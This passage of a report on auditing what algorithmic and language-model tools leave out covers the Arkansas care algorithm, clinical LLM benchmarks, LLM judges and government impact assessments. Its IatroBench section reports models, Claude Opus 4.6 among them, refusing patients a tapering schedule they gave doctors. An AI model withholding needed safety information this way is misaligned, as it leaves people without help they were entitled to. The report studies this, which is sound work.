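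The software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that omitted diabetes, which Fries later estimated had adversely affected about 19% of beneficiaries. The vendor had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, producing wrong results for hundreds of people and in most cases lowering their hours. The cerebral palsy error counts here as mismeasurement rather than omission, because the algorithm was meant to include the condition.

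The vendor and the designer disputed part of this. The vendor's president accepted that the cerebral palsy fault was an error, but said the company had believed it was using the right version for diabetes. New York used the same version. Fries called the choice between the two versions very marginal and denied that leaving out diabetes was an error, although in his report to the state he rated the other version a slightly better match for Arkansas.

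The official appeals gave almost no sign of these faults. At one point, 196 people had appealed and only nine had won, mostly Legal Aid clients who argued on procedural grounds. An auditor who treated a failed appeal as proof of a correct decision would have concluded that the algorithm was right in about 95% of these cases. But neither the people appealing nor the agency knew that the software was at fault. In Idaho, which had a similar system, a lawyer told Lecher that the officials who heard appeals felt they lacked both the authority and the expertise to question the formula.

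The content of complaints is therefore better evidence than their success rate. An auditor in Arkansas could have grouped complaints by diagnosis and compared each person's new hours with the hours nurses had last assigned. If hours had fallen more for people with cerebral palsy than for others with similar needs, the auditor would have had reason to examine how the software handled that diagnosis. For diabetes, the auditor could have used the single-change test.

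The nurses' decisions would not have settled who was right. The state argued that the old system was open to favouritism and arbitrary choices, though beneficiaries pointed to a lack of evidence for this. Complaints are also one-sided, since the 43% whose hours rose had little reason to complain. Some complaints were about money. The algorithm set each person's tier, but the state decided how many hours went with each tier, and De Liban thought people were getting too little help in general, which adding diabetes to the software would not have fixed.

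The courts did not rule on what the algorithm had left out. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, a state judge found in May 2018 that the agency had given the public inadequate notice of the change, and barred it from using the algorithm until it had adopted the rule properly. The agency issued a new rule while its appeal was pending, so the state supreme court dismissed the case as moot (Womack, 2019, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*). The state moved to a new system in 2019, and De Liban told The Markup that its eligibility assessment removed about 30% of the people who had previously qualified (*Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?*, 2020). After another lawsuit over cuts to home care, the agency agreed to pay $460,000 (Legal Aid of Arkansas, 2023, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*).

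## Finding what a generated summary or recommendation leaves out

Suppose the hospital replaces the ranked list with a language model. Each morning the model reads a patient's notes, writes a short summary and recommends whether the patient should go home early. An auditor can no longer use the training label to find out which considerations the tool includes, because its developers trained it to continue text and then to give answers that people prefer, not to predict anything about discharge. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, argue that neither kind of training represents how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary scan.

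The model may mention patient A's daughter on Monday and leave her out on Tuesday, so each entry in the gap table's display column has to be a rate, which the auditor estimates from a sample. If the model leaves her out of one summary in ten, an auditor who reads 20 summaries still has a 12% chance of finding her in all of them.

The auditor also has to know what the text should contain. The auditor can compare a summary with the patient's notes, but a recommendation has no source text to check against, so somebody must first decide what a good one would include.

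### How often models leave things out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures the safety of medical advice from AI on 100 cases, adapted from real ones in which a doctor wrote to a specialist for advice. Three doctors rated each of 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases from 1 (harmful) to 9 (essential). Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counted as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counted as an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors agreed that it was.

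The current version of the benchmark tested 20 recent language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering, mostly in May and June 2026. The systems made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.

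The omission figure may be too high, because the grading software often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might not treat as part of the question. On the other hand, the doctors rated only medical harm to the patient, so an answer that left out a relative's exhaustion would not have been rated worse.

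In April 2026, Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 generalist doctors in the United States each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional references, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored higher when doctors could use AI. But the doctors left out many of GPT-5.4's good recommendations, and they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have beaten both. An auditor should therefore compare the final decision with the generated text, because people can drop considerations that the model included as well as miss those that an aid fails to flag.

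Omissions are not the main problem in every task. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 30 models on the records of 405 people with a cancer of the upper throat. The models included GPT-5.1, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and many smaller ones. The researchers split each patient's care into up to six phases and wrote 17,688 criteria for good answers. The table shows how often the models failed the criteria about decisions.

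| Phase of care | Decision left out | Decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Work-up (choosing tests) | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging (how far the cancer has spread) | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Side effects of treatment | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 30.4% | 1.0% |

During work-up, a model has to come up with the list of tests the patient needs. The models often proposed a biopsy and scans but left out hepatitis B screening, or hearing and dental checks before treatment. Staging requires a specific answer, so the models nearly always gave one, though it was often wrong. A recommendation about early discharge is more like work-up, because nothing requires the model to mention night-time care.

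The rates in the table pool all 30 models, which varied greatly. During work-up, GPT-5.1 left out 1.9% of the required decisions and Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model, left out 27.7%. An auditor should measure the model the hospital uses, on the hospital's own cases.

A model may also leave out something it knows. For *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) wrote 60 medical scenarios in which a cautious answer could leave someone in danger, and registered the hypotheses before the main test. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large each answered every scenario ten times. In 22 cases, the models received one version from a patient and another from a doctor. In one pair, a patient had ten days of an anxiety drug left and no doctor willing to prescribe more, and stopping suddenly could cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule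 for reducing the dose in all five graded answers, but gave one to a psychiatrist in all five.

Across the five models that Gringras could compare, answers to patients scored 0.38 points worse for omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers, including its own. When Gemini 3 Flash graded them, the gap was 0.22 points, and most of it came from Llama 4. The evidence that models withhold more from patients is therefore stronger than the evidence about which model does it most. The scenarios deliberately set caution against helpfulness, so these results don't show how often models withhold information in ordinary use.

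The two graders disagreed widely about harmful omissions. Claude found a harmful omission in 551 of the 767 answers that both graded, but Gemini gave 477 of those 551 a perfect score for omissions. Gringras blames the scoring guide that Gemini used, because two doctors who applied it to 100 answers agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other. Claude may also have been too harsh, and only seven of the answers the doctors checked had a score from Claude. An auditor who reports an omission rate should therefore also report who or what did the grading.

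Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of a language model that advised staff at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. The model gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. Unsuitable medication accounted for 46.2% of these and missing a critical possible diagnosis for 31.6%. Clinicians at least partly followed the harmful advice in 59% of these cases, although a later review found no patient who had been harmed as a result.

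### Why an automated checker misses the gap

A hospital that generates hundreds of summaries a day can't have a doctor check each one, so it might use a second language model to check them. AI developers call this model a judge.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple version of the judge's task. They deleted about 10% of the lines from poems, lists of numbers and proposed changes to computer code, gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version, and asked which lines were missing. They scored the answers with F1, a measure that falls if a model overlooks missing lines or names lines that weren't deleted. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%. No model scored above 40.0% on the code changes, where losing a line can break a program.

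The models were much better at finding additions than omissions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. The researchers suggest this is because a language model uses a mechanism called attention to look up relevant pieces of its input, and a deleted line leaves nothing to look up. In support of this, marking each deletion with a placeholder improved scores by an average of 35.7%.

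These models are now old. A program can also compare two versions of a poem without AI. But a medical summary rewords and shortens its source, so matching lines won't reveal what is missing, and a checker can't mark the gaps without already knowing where they are.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues tested judges on this harder task. They studied AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Fox's contact address is at Composo, which sells AI evaluation, and one of the judges is the team's own production system. The company has a commercial interest in better ways to check AI output, though the paper reports modest success and the team has released its test cases and prompts.

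The researchers needed notes with a known omission. They first considered using notes written by clinicians as the standard, but all 98 that they checked differed from the recorded conversation in at least one important way. They therefore built their own standard:

1. A model listed the facts in the transcript of a consultation without seeing the note, and three other models checked the list.
2. The researchers used the list to repair the clinician's note, which gave them a "clean" note.
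3. They deleted one fact from the clean note to make a flawed copy.
4. Models from different developers checked that the fact had really gone and that the note still read naturally.

Of the 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed the last step, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. The main test set has 293 pairs with an omission and 202 in which the flawed copy has something added or altered.

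A judge scored both notes in each pair. Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the flawed note gets the lower score, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.50. Fox and colleagues tried eight designs for the judge with a model from the GPT family. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Two of the designs had similar results with a Gemini model.

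Even these figures overstate how well the judges would work in a hospital, which has only one version of each summary. When the best design assessed notes one at a time, it flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Remedies that failed

Telling the judge to look for omissions and answer yes or no raised the share of flawed notes it flagged to about 40%, but the judge also flagged 32% of the clean notes. Asking for a score out of 10 instead made it flag fewer notes of both kinds. Asking eight times and combining the answers helped slightly.

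The team's production judge had an instruction not to treat omissions as errors. Deleting it did not help, but adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% without increasing false alarms. The judge still flagged 12.1% of clean notes. The researchers also used software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. One rewritten prompt improved results by 5.2 percentage points on the cases used to select it, but did 2.3 points worse than the original on new cases.

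Letting the judge reason for longer before answering raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 for one prompt. But it also made judges better at finding added content, so the difference between the two tasks remained.

Human reviewers may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions, a similar share to factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison is loose.

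### Checking one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts that the note should contain and then check whether each one was there. This worked better than asking "Is anything missing?", which gives a judge nothing specific to look for.

Researchers compared two versions of a system that checks notes for missing facts. In the first, one model lists the facts without seeing the note, another removes weak items and grades the rest by severity, and a third marks each remaining fact as present or absent. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The second version lists and checks the facts in a single prompt, gives the model time to reason, and flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10.

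| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes missing a critical fact that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What the user receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 summaries and 100 of them have an omission. At these rates, the separate steps would flag about 25 of the 100, along with 24 complete summaries. The single prompt would flag about 37 of the 100, along with 56 complete summaries. The single prompt finds more omissions, but staff would have to reread each flagged summary against the notes. With the separate steps, staff would know which fact to look for.

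The hospital should not treat an unflagged summary as safe. In this example, 10% of all summaries have an omission, and so do about 8% of those that pass the check with the separate steps and about 7% of those that pass with the single prompt.

Most of the benefit comes from asking for a separate verdict on each fact. When the researchers gave a judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. Separate verdicts raised it to 0.79. Averaging the verdicts loses much of this gain, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. In a smaller test set, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the flawed notes, compared with 7.6% for a cut-off on the average at the same rate of false alarms.

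The method resembles the way the researchers built the test, which could give it an unfair advantage. A simpler fact-checking recipe with different prompts did about as well on the paired test, which eases this concern somewhat. The researchers also tried both the separate steps and the single prompt on 261 notes from commercial scribes. When the separate steps flagged a note with a known omission, they named that omission in 34 of 45 cases. But false alarms rose to 22.4% for the separate steps and 44.2% for the single prompt, so a hospital would have to set its own threshold using its own notes. No independent clinician has yet confirmed that doctors would regard the test's omissions as failures.

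### A worked example

Suppose the language model writes this summary for patient A: "Recovering well from pneumonia. Walks with a frame. Antibiotics until Thursday. Lives with his daughter. Suitable for early discharge." Every sentence is true. A checker that has not seen the summary goes through the ward's notes and lists the facts below, with a severity grade for each.

| Fact in the ward's notes | Severity | In the summary? |
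|---|---|---|
| He needs antibiotics until Thursday | Critical | Yes |
| He cannot get to the toilet alone at night | Critical | No |
| He lives with his daughter | Supporting | Yes |
| His daughter starts a new job on Monday | Supporting | No |
| He slept badly on his first night in hospital | Peripheral | No |

The second row triggers a flag, so the bed manager can now ask who will help the patient at night. The other two missing facts do not trigger a flag.

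The table has no row for whether the daughter has agreed to help, because nobody on the ward wrote it down. Fact-by-fact checking can find only what the source contains, so the auditor should add fixed questions from the panel's list, such as "Does the summary show whether a relative has agreed to provide care?" If the answer is no, the auditor should look in the notes. If the notes contain the information, the model left it out. Otherwise, the ward needs to ask the daughter. The same questions work for a recommendation, which has no source to compare it with.

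Models are poor at detecting such gaps unaided. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. As the researchers cut the patient's history to 20% of the full information, the rate at which models classed a case as not yet decidable rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

Both versions of fact-by-fact checking fail when a summary omits the main statement of a fact but mentions the fact elsewhere. Suppose a longer summary has a section headed "Help needed at home" that doesn't mention nights, while a line under "Physiotherapy" says the patient needs someone to steady him on the way to the toilet. A checker will mark the fact as present, but a bed manager who reads only the first section will miss it. Among the 57 notes with this kind of omission in Fox and colleagues' study, the separate steps flagged none and the single prompt flagged four, about as many as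 its false-alarm rate would produce.

Whether such a fact is missing is debatable, since a careful reader would find it. But in 55 of the 61 cases of this kind that the researchers built, the surviving mention was under a different heading, where a hurried reader could easily overlook it. The researchers suggest checking each section of a note separately but have not tested this. For the discharge summary, the auditor could check whether each critical fact appears under the heading where the bed manager will look for it.

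### What a good summary may leave out

A summary that included everything would be as long as the notes, and the bed manager would stop reading it. A checker that flags every missing fact is therefore useless. One method that Fox and colleagues tested checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of the clean notes.

Grading facts by severity deals with much of this problem, because the checker can ignore missing facts that don't matter, but the results depend heavily on the threshold. When the researchers extended their rule from critical facts to supporting ones, it caught 59.0% of the notes with an omission but also flagged 35.7% of the clean notes, because doctors often leave supporting facts out of good notes.

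Graders need written definitions to apply the grades consistently. Without them, two models grading the same details agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With definitions, another pair of models reached 0.66. The grades may still be too severe. A doctor on the research team regraded ten facts that the system had graded critical, and at first agreed about only one. After considering the context, the doctor agreed about six and thought that all ten mattered clinically.

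Severity also depends on whose interests count. A grader who considers only medical harm to the patient would call the daughter's new job peripheral, and the checker would ignore it every time. The panel should therefore grade its own list before anyone sees a summary, and grade each item for the decision at hand. The ability to climb stairs may be critical for a patient going home to a third-floor flat but irrelevant for one going to a nursing home.

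The hospital can also prevent omissions by naming the critical items in its request to the model. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of asking about the same cases. A broad request for the patient's status and next step lowered the quality of decisions in all 30 models, compared with a request that named the task. A detailed list of points to cover improved decisions in 28 of the 30, usually only slightly, but it also made 28 models less faithful to the patient's records. In one case, a model given the longer request reported an inflamed oesophagus that nobody had confirmed.

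A request that mentions night-time care could lead the model to invent an arrangement for it. The hospital would need a separate check for unsupported statements, because a score based on how many facts are present doesn't fall when the model makes something up.

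## What impact assessments ask, and what they fail to ask

An algorithmic impact assessment is a written account of how a system could affect people. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* describes it as a way to assess a system's effects on society before its introduction and throughout its use. A technical auditor runs the system and measures the results, whereas an official can complete an impact assessment without running it, by answering questions about its purpose, its data, the people it affects and its safeguards. The impact assessment might be the only official document in which anyone could record that the discharge tool ignores carers, so it matters whether the questions would prompt someone to record it.

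### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an assessment and publish the final results before a system goes into production. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the form, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about consultation and safeguards, worth up to 77. The score puts each project in one of four impact levels. Projects at higher levels need stronger safeguards, such as stricter peer review.

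The Secretariat published the wording of the questions in *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). Several let departments raise considerations that the form's designers did not foresee. Departments must describe any trade-offs between clients' interests and the programme's objectives. They must also report harms that clients, journalists, auditors or parliamentary committees have raised about the existing service, and concerns that came up in consultation, including any under "Other".

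Other questions are narrower, such as which clients will suffer the most significant negative impacts and whether the department consulted the clients most affected. The form covers effects on staff and, in two places, effects on the environment, but it has no question about clients' families.

The form also has no direct question about a predictive tool's target. It has a question about whether the system considers only relevant information, but none about whether relevant information is missing. The nearest one is whether the system uses everything the client provided, and a hospital that never asked patient A about his daughter could truthfully answer yes.

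### The discharge tool on Canada's form

The directive doesn't apply to hospitals, but anyone may reuse the form. The table shows how a hospital might answer some of its questions about the discharge tool.

| Subject of the question | Answer the hospital might give | Could the daughter's 60 hours come up? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-offs between client interests and programme objectives | Freeing beds against the risk of readmission | Yes, but only if the writer thinks beyond patients |
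| Harms already raised about the service | None on file | Yes, if a carers' group has complained |
| Impact on the health and well-being of individuals | Little to no impact, because doctors make the final decision | Yes, because she is an individual |
| Impact on the economic interests of individuals | Little to no impact | Yes, if she might lose her job |
| Clients who will suffer most | Frail patients who live alone | No, because she is not a client |
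| Any decision to exclude certain data | No | No, because nobody decided to exclude her |
| Outside groups consulted | None | Yes, if the hospital consults a carers' charity |

An official could honestly give every answer in the middle column. The question about excluded data would reveal a deliberate omission, but not one that nobody noticed.

Mentioning the daughter would hardly change the score. On an earlier version of the form, an answer of "little to no impact" earned one point. If the four answers are worth one to four points, raising both the health and the economic answers from the lowest to the highest would add six points, or less than 4% of the maximum score. The questions about data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for all the questions about impact.

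Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for safeguards, since a department gets no credit for those it is unsure about, but it can understate risks. A hospital that had never asked carers about their health would have to choose "little to no impact", while one that surveyed them and found severe strain would get a higher risk score.

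Consultation also carries little weight in the scoring. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points for consultation and safeguards gets 15% off its risk score. Only 10 of those points are for consultation, so a department could consult nobody, earn the other 67 (87%), and still get the full reduction.

An auditor should therefore pay more attention to the written answers than to the score. A hospital could also learn more from the same form by answering each impact question separately for every group on the panel's list.

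### What departments wrote

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that sorts the approximately 300,000 employment insurance claims awaiting recalculation each year. The model predicts whether recalculating a claim would raise, lower or not change the person's benefit, so that the department can close claims where it expects no change.

The department answered the question about trade-offs with "No trade-offs." It used one paragraph about reducing the backlog and officers' workload to answer six questions, including why the system would have little effect on people's rights and on their equality and privacy. It used another passage, about officers' time, to explain why the system would have little effect on both people's health and the environment.

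The department chose "little to no impact" for economic interests, even though it had identified people who would lose money. It put the model's accuracy in identifying unchanged claims at 90%, and described the worst case as a person who was due a higher benefit but whose claim the model marked as unchanged.

If 90% means that nine in ten claims marked as unchanged were marked correctly, closing 100,000 of them would leave about 10,000 with the wrong benefit, some too low and some too high. The form did not ask for that number. Officers check some of these claims at random and recalculate any that a client asks about, but people who don't know they are owed money have little reason to ask.

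The system scored 30 points, 18 from questions about data and 5 from the questions on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment. That total put it at Level 1, where the directive required no peer review. Because the department had given its own system a low rating, it did not need an outside reviewer, who might have challenged that rating. The department also had not consulted anyone outside the federal government.

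Canada's immigration department (IRCC) answered more carefully in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), which covers two rule-based tools for sorting work permit applications. The tools can find a routine applicant eligible, but they cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. Officers handle the remaining applications and make every final decision. IRCC concluded that the tools themselves cause no negative impacts.

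That conclusion leaves out people whom the tools do not select. If routine applications move faster, the others might wait longer. IRCC expected the opposite, because officers would have more time for complex cases. An auditor could check this by comparing waiting times before and after the change. The version of the form that IRCC completed had no question about this risk. The 2025 revision includes a question about whether being left out of a tool's use could harm anyone, so revising a form can close this kind of gap.

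IRCC also answered that the stakes of the decisions were very high, yet rated their impact on people's economic interests as little to none. It was probably thinking of the whole decision in the first answer and only of its tools in the second. An auditor should check whether each answer describes the decision or the tool, because a tool that only sorts cases can seem harmless when assessed apart from the decision.

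These two assessments can't show how departments usually answer, but a third has a similar weakness. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for another project to clear old benefit claims rates the effect on rights as little to none because the only impact would be a change in the benefit "owing or owed".

### Whether assessments change systems

There is little evidence that completed assessments have led to changes in systems. Canadian departments complete the form at the design stage and again before launch, so comparing the two versions could show what changed. But the directive requires them to publish only the final results. An auditor inside a department should ask for the design-stage version.

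*The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) treats how organisations respond to an assessment's findings as one of the most important open questions. It describes a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California. During the assessment, a front-page news story about the pilot appeared. In a case like this, it would be hard to tell whether the assessment or the publicity caused any later change.

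Governments have longer experience with other kinds of impact assessment. *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review by the Scottish Government, reports that officials often do only the minimum. Studies of regulatory assessments in the EU, Germany, Sweden and the UK found that officials tended to start them late in policymaking. In the Netherlands, officials tended to complete the template so late that they had little room to consider alternatives. A hospital that has already signed a contract for a discharge tool may likewise be willing to add a line to the display but not to reconsider the target.

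Canada has at least kept revising the form. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), the team in charge calls the form a work in progress and has updated its criteria, requirements and scoring since the directive took effect.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price their life or health insurance. The current text is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The assessment must contain:

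- the process in which the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected in that specific context
- the specific risks of harm to those people and groups
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The duty does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act partly because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for this class of system. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the original date was 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market by the new date come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards.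 Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 27 is better suited than Canada's form to finding people whom a tool overlooks, because it refers to everyone the system is likely to affect, not just clients. A hospital that took this seriously would list carers and the patients waiting in the emergency department. But it has to assess risks only to the groups it lists, so if it left out carers, it wouldn't have to assess the risks to them. The article doesn't require the hospital to consult anyone who might point out the omission. The assessment also concerns fundamental rights, and an official may not see a daughter's lost sleep as a rights issue.

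An organisation may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the system's provider. After piloting its own rights assessment, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) similarly recommended that public bodies share their knowledge, especially municipalities that use the same algorithms. Reusing assessments saves work, but it also spreads omissions. An assessment from a town with plenty of community nurses might reasonably include little about carers, and a hospital in a town with few nurses could copy it without noticing the difference.

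The hospital can also refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating some answers. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a European digital rights network, warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the rights assessment to data protection risks. For the discharge tool, a narrower assessment could overlook the daughter, because a data protection assessment concentrates on the people whose data a system uses, and the tool holds almost no data about her.

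Much will depend on the questionnaire that organisations have to complete and send to the authorities. The European Commission was still preparing a template in 2025. A template that lets organisations write in the affected groups would make it easier to include carers than one with a fixed list of boxes.

### A rule that fixes one measure

New York City regulates hiring tools with a much narrower requirement. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have a recent independent audit of the tool. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

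Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratios, and an employer can't substitute a paragraph about efficiency for them. But the audit detects only differences in selection rates between the groups it compares. A tool that chose candidates at random would have ratios close to 1, even though it ignored whether they could do the job.

A similar rule for the discharge tool would compare how often men and women go home early, but it would reveal nothing about the patients' relatives. A fixed measure makes sense for a consideration a regulator has already identified, such as racial discrimination, but it can't identify new ones.

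### When the measured impact is not the harm

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss et al., 2021) argues that impact assessments do not measure harm directly. People suffer harm in their own circumstances, but institutions need something they can measure and compare across cases, so they agree on standard categories and call changes in them "impacts". An impact is therefore a proxy for harm, and it can miss the harm it is meant to represent.

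The main example is environmental assessment, in which experts estimate how much a project would change the level of pollutants in a river compared with not building it. The assessment does not explicitly measure the harms to people living nearby, who might become ill, lose crops or stop enjoying the river. Connecting pollution to a child's illness might take a chemist, a doctor and a psychologist working together.

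A hospital whose impact assessment form covers only patients can complete it correctly and still learn nothing about carers. Metcalf and colleagues recommend defining impacts as close as possible to the actual harms, with help from affected communities and several kinds of expert. For a discharge tool, "hours of care that relatives must give" is closer to the harm than "impact on well-being".

They also argue that an assessment doesn't make anyone accountable unless it goes to a body with the power to order changes or provide a remedy. US environmental law lets agencies demand changes from developers, but a company that commissions an assessment of its own effects on human rights usually decides for itself which findings to act on. Public criticism may put pressure on the company, but only if the public learns of the problem.

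There is a good case for standard forms despite these faults. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* describes many proposed assessment methods with widely differing origins and aims. If each department chose its own method, outsiders would struggle to compare results, and a department could avoid awkward subjects by choosing a method that left them out. Metcalf and colleagues themselves accept that agreed categories give people something to act on. The repeated paragraph in the employment insurance assessment is easy to spot because the department had to answer fixed questions and publish the answers.

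A standard form could keep these benefits and include a direct question about omissions, such as "Which considerations relevant to this decision does the system leave out, and who considers them instead?" Many officials would probably write "none", so the form should use the same prompts as the panel: a warning that the first answer is probably incomplete, and a target of at least three items.

### The legal duty to consider relevant factors

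In many countries, a court can overturn a public body's decision if the body ignored something the law required it to consider. This duty is older than any of these impact assessment forms.

The leading US case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had required new cars to have either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. It withdrew the rule because manufacturers planned to fit mostly detachable automatic belts, which it doubted would save many lives. The Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court explained that an agency acts unlawfully if it has "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". The agency had overlooked an option, much as the discharge tool never proposes a night nurse.

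English law gives decision-makers more discretion over what to consider. In *R (Friends of the Earth) v Heathrow Airport* (2020), the UK Supreme Court distinguished between factors that a statute requires a public body to consider, factors that it forbids the body to consider, and factors that it leaves optional. Ignoring an optional factor is unlawful only if the factor is so obviously material that no reasonable decision-maker would have ignored it. The court also distinguished never thinking about an optional factor from considering it and giving it no weight. An auditor similarly separates unnoticed omissions from deliberate ones.

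Neither rule requires software to represent every relevant factor, because the duty falls on the public body. A hospital can lawfully use a tool that predicts only readmission if its staff consider whatever else the law requires. Under Dutch data protection guidance, people who review automated decisions should likewise consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm does not use (Digital Policy Alert, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, 2025).

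An incomplete tool can create a legal risk. Suppose a statute requires public hospitals to take carers into account when discharging patients. If a bed manager works only from the tool's ranked list, and nobody else asks about a patient's carer, the hospital is probably breaking the law, however accurate the tool's percentages are. If no statute mentions carers, an English court would ask whether the burden on them was so obvious that no reasonable hospital would ignore it. That test is hard to meet, so many of the omissions an auditor finds will be lawful.

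The hospital should still record its reasons when it decides to leave a consideration out. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court rejected justifications that the agency's lawyers supplied after the decision. An impact assessment lets a public body record its reasons in advance, but an answer of "no trade-offs" would give its lawyers very little to cite in defending the decision.

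## Estimating what the audit missed and deciding what to do

No audit can prove that its list of considerations is complete, because auditors can check only for things somebody has thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise cautions that when red teams try to make an AI system fail and find no risks, the risks are not necessarily low. Red teams also have no accepted standard for deciding when they have done enough, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*. An auditor can still roughly estimate how much is missing, which helps the hospital decide whether to keep looking.

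### Comparing two auditors' lists

Software engineers use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain in a document after an inspection. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark them and let them go, then later catch a second batch and count how many are marked. If most are, the population is probably small. In an inspection, each inspector's list of defects takes the place of one catch.

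Suppose two auditors separately list the considerations that bear on early discharge. The first finds 18 and the second finds 15, with 9 in common, so together they have found 24. The first auditor found 9 of the second auditor's 15, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all the considerations, the total is 30, because 18 is 60% of 30.

This simple estimate is unreliable when the numbers are small, so statisticians often use Chapman's formula instead. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of items on both, the estimated total is:

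(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

Here that is 19 × 16 / 10 − 1, or about 29, which suggests the auditors missed about five considerations. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 4, so the 95% range runs from the 24 already found to about 37. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer such a range to a single figure because it gives more information.

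Chapman's formula allows for one auditor being better than the other, but it assumes that every consideration is equally easy to find. Suppose both auditors used to manage hospitals, and there are 12 further considerations that no hospital manager would think of. Those 12 would not change either auditor's list, so the formula would still give 29 when the true total was about 41.

The auditors also have to work independently on the same task. If they discuss the decision first, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will fall. If they divide the work, so that one reads the law while the other interviews carers, their lists will overlap less. If the lists shared only two items, the formula would give a total of about 100, mostly because the auditors had looked in different places.

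### How well the method worked in software inspections

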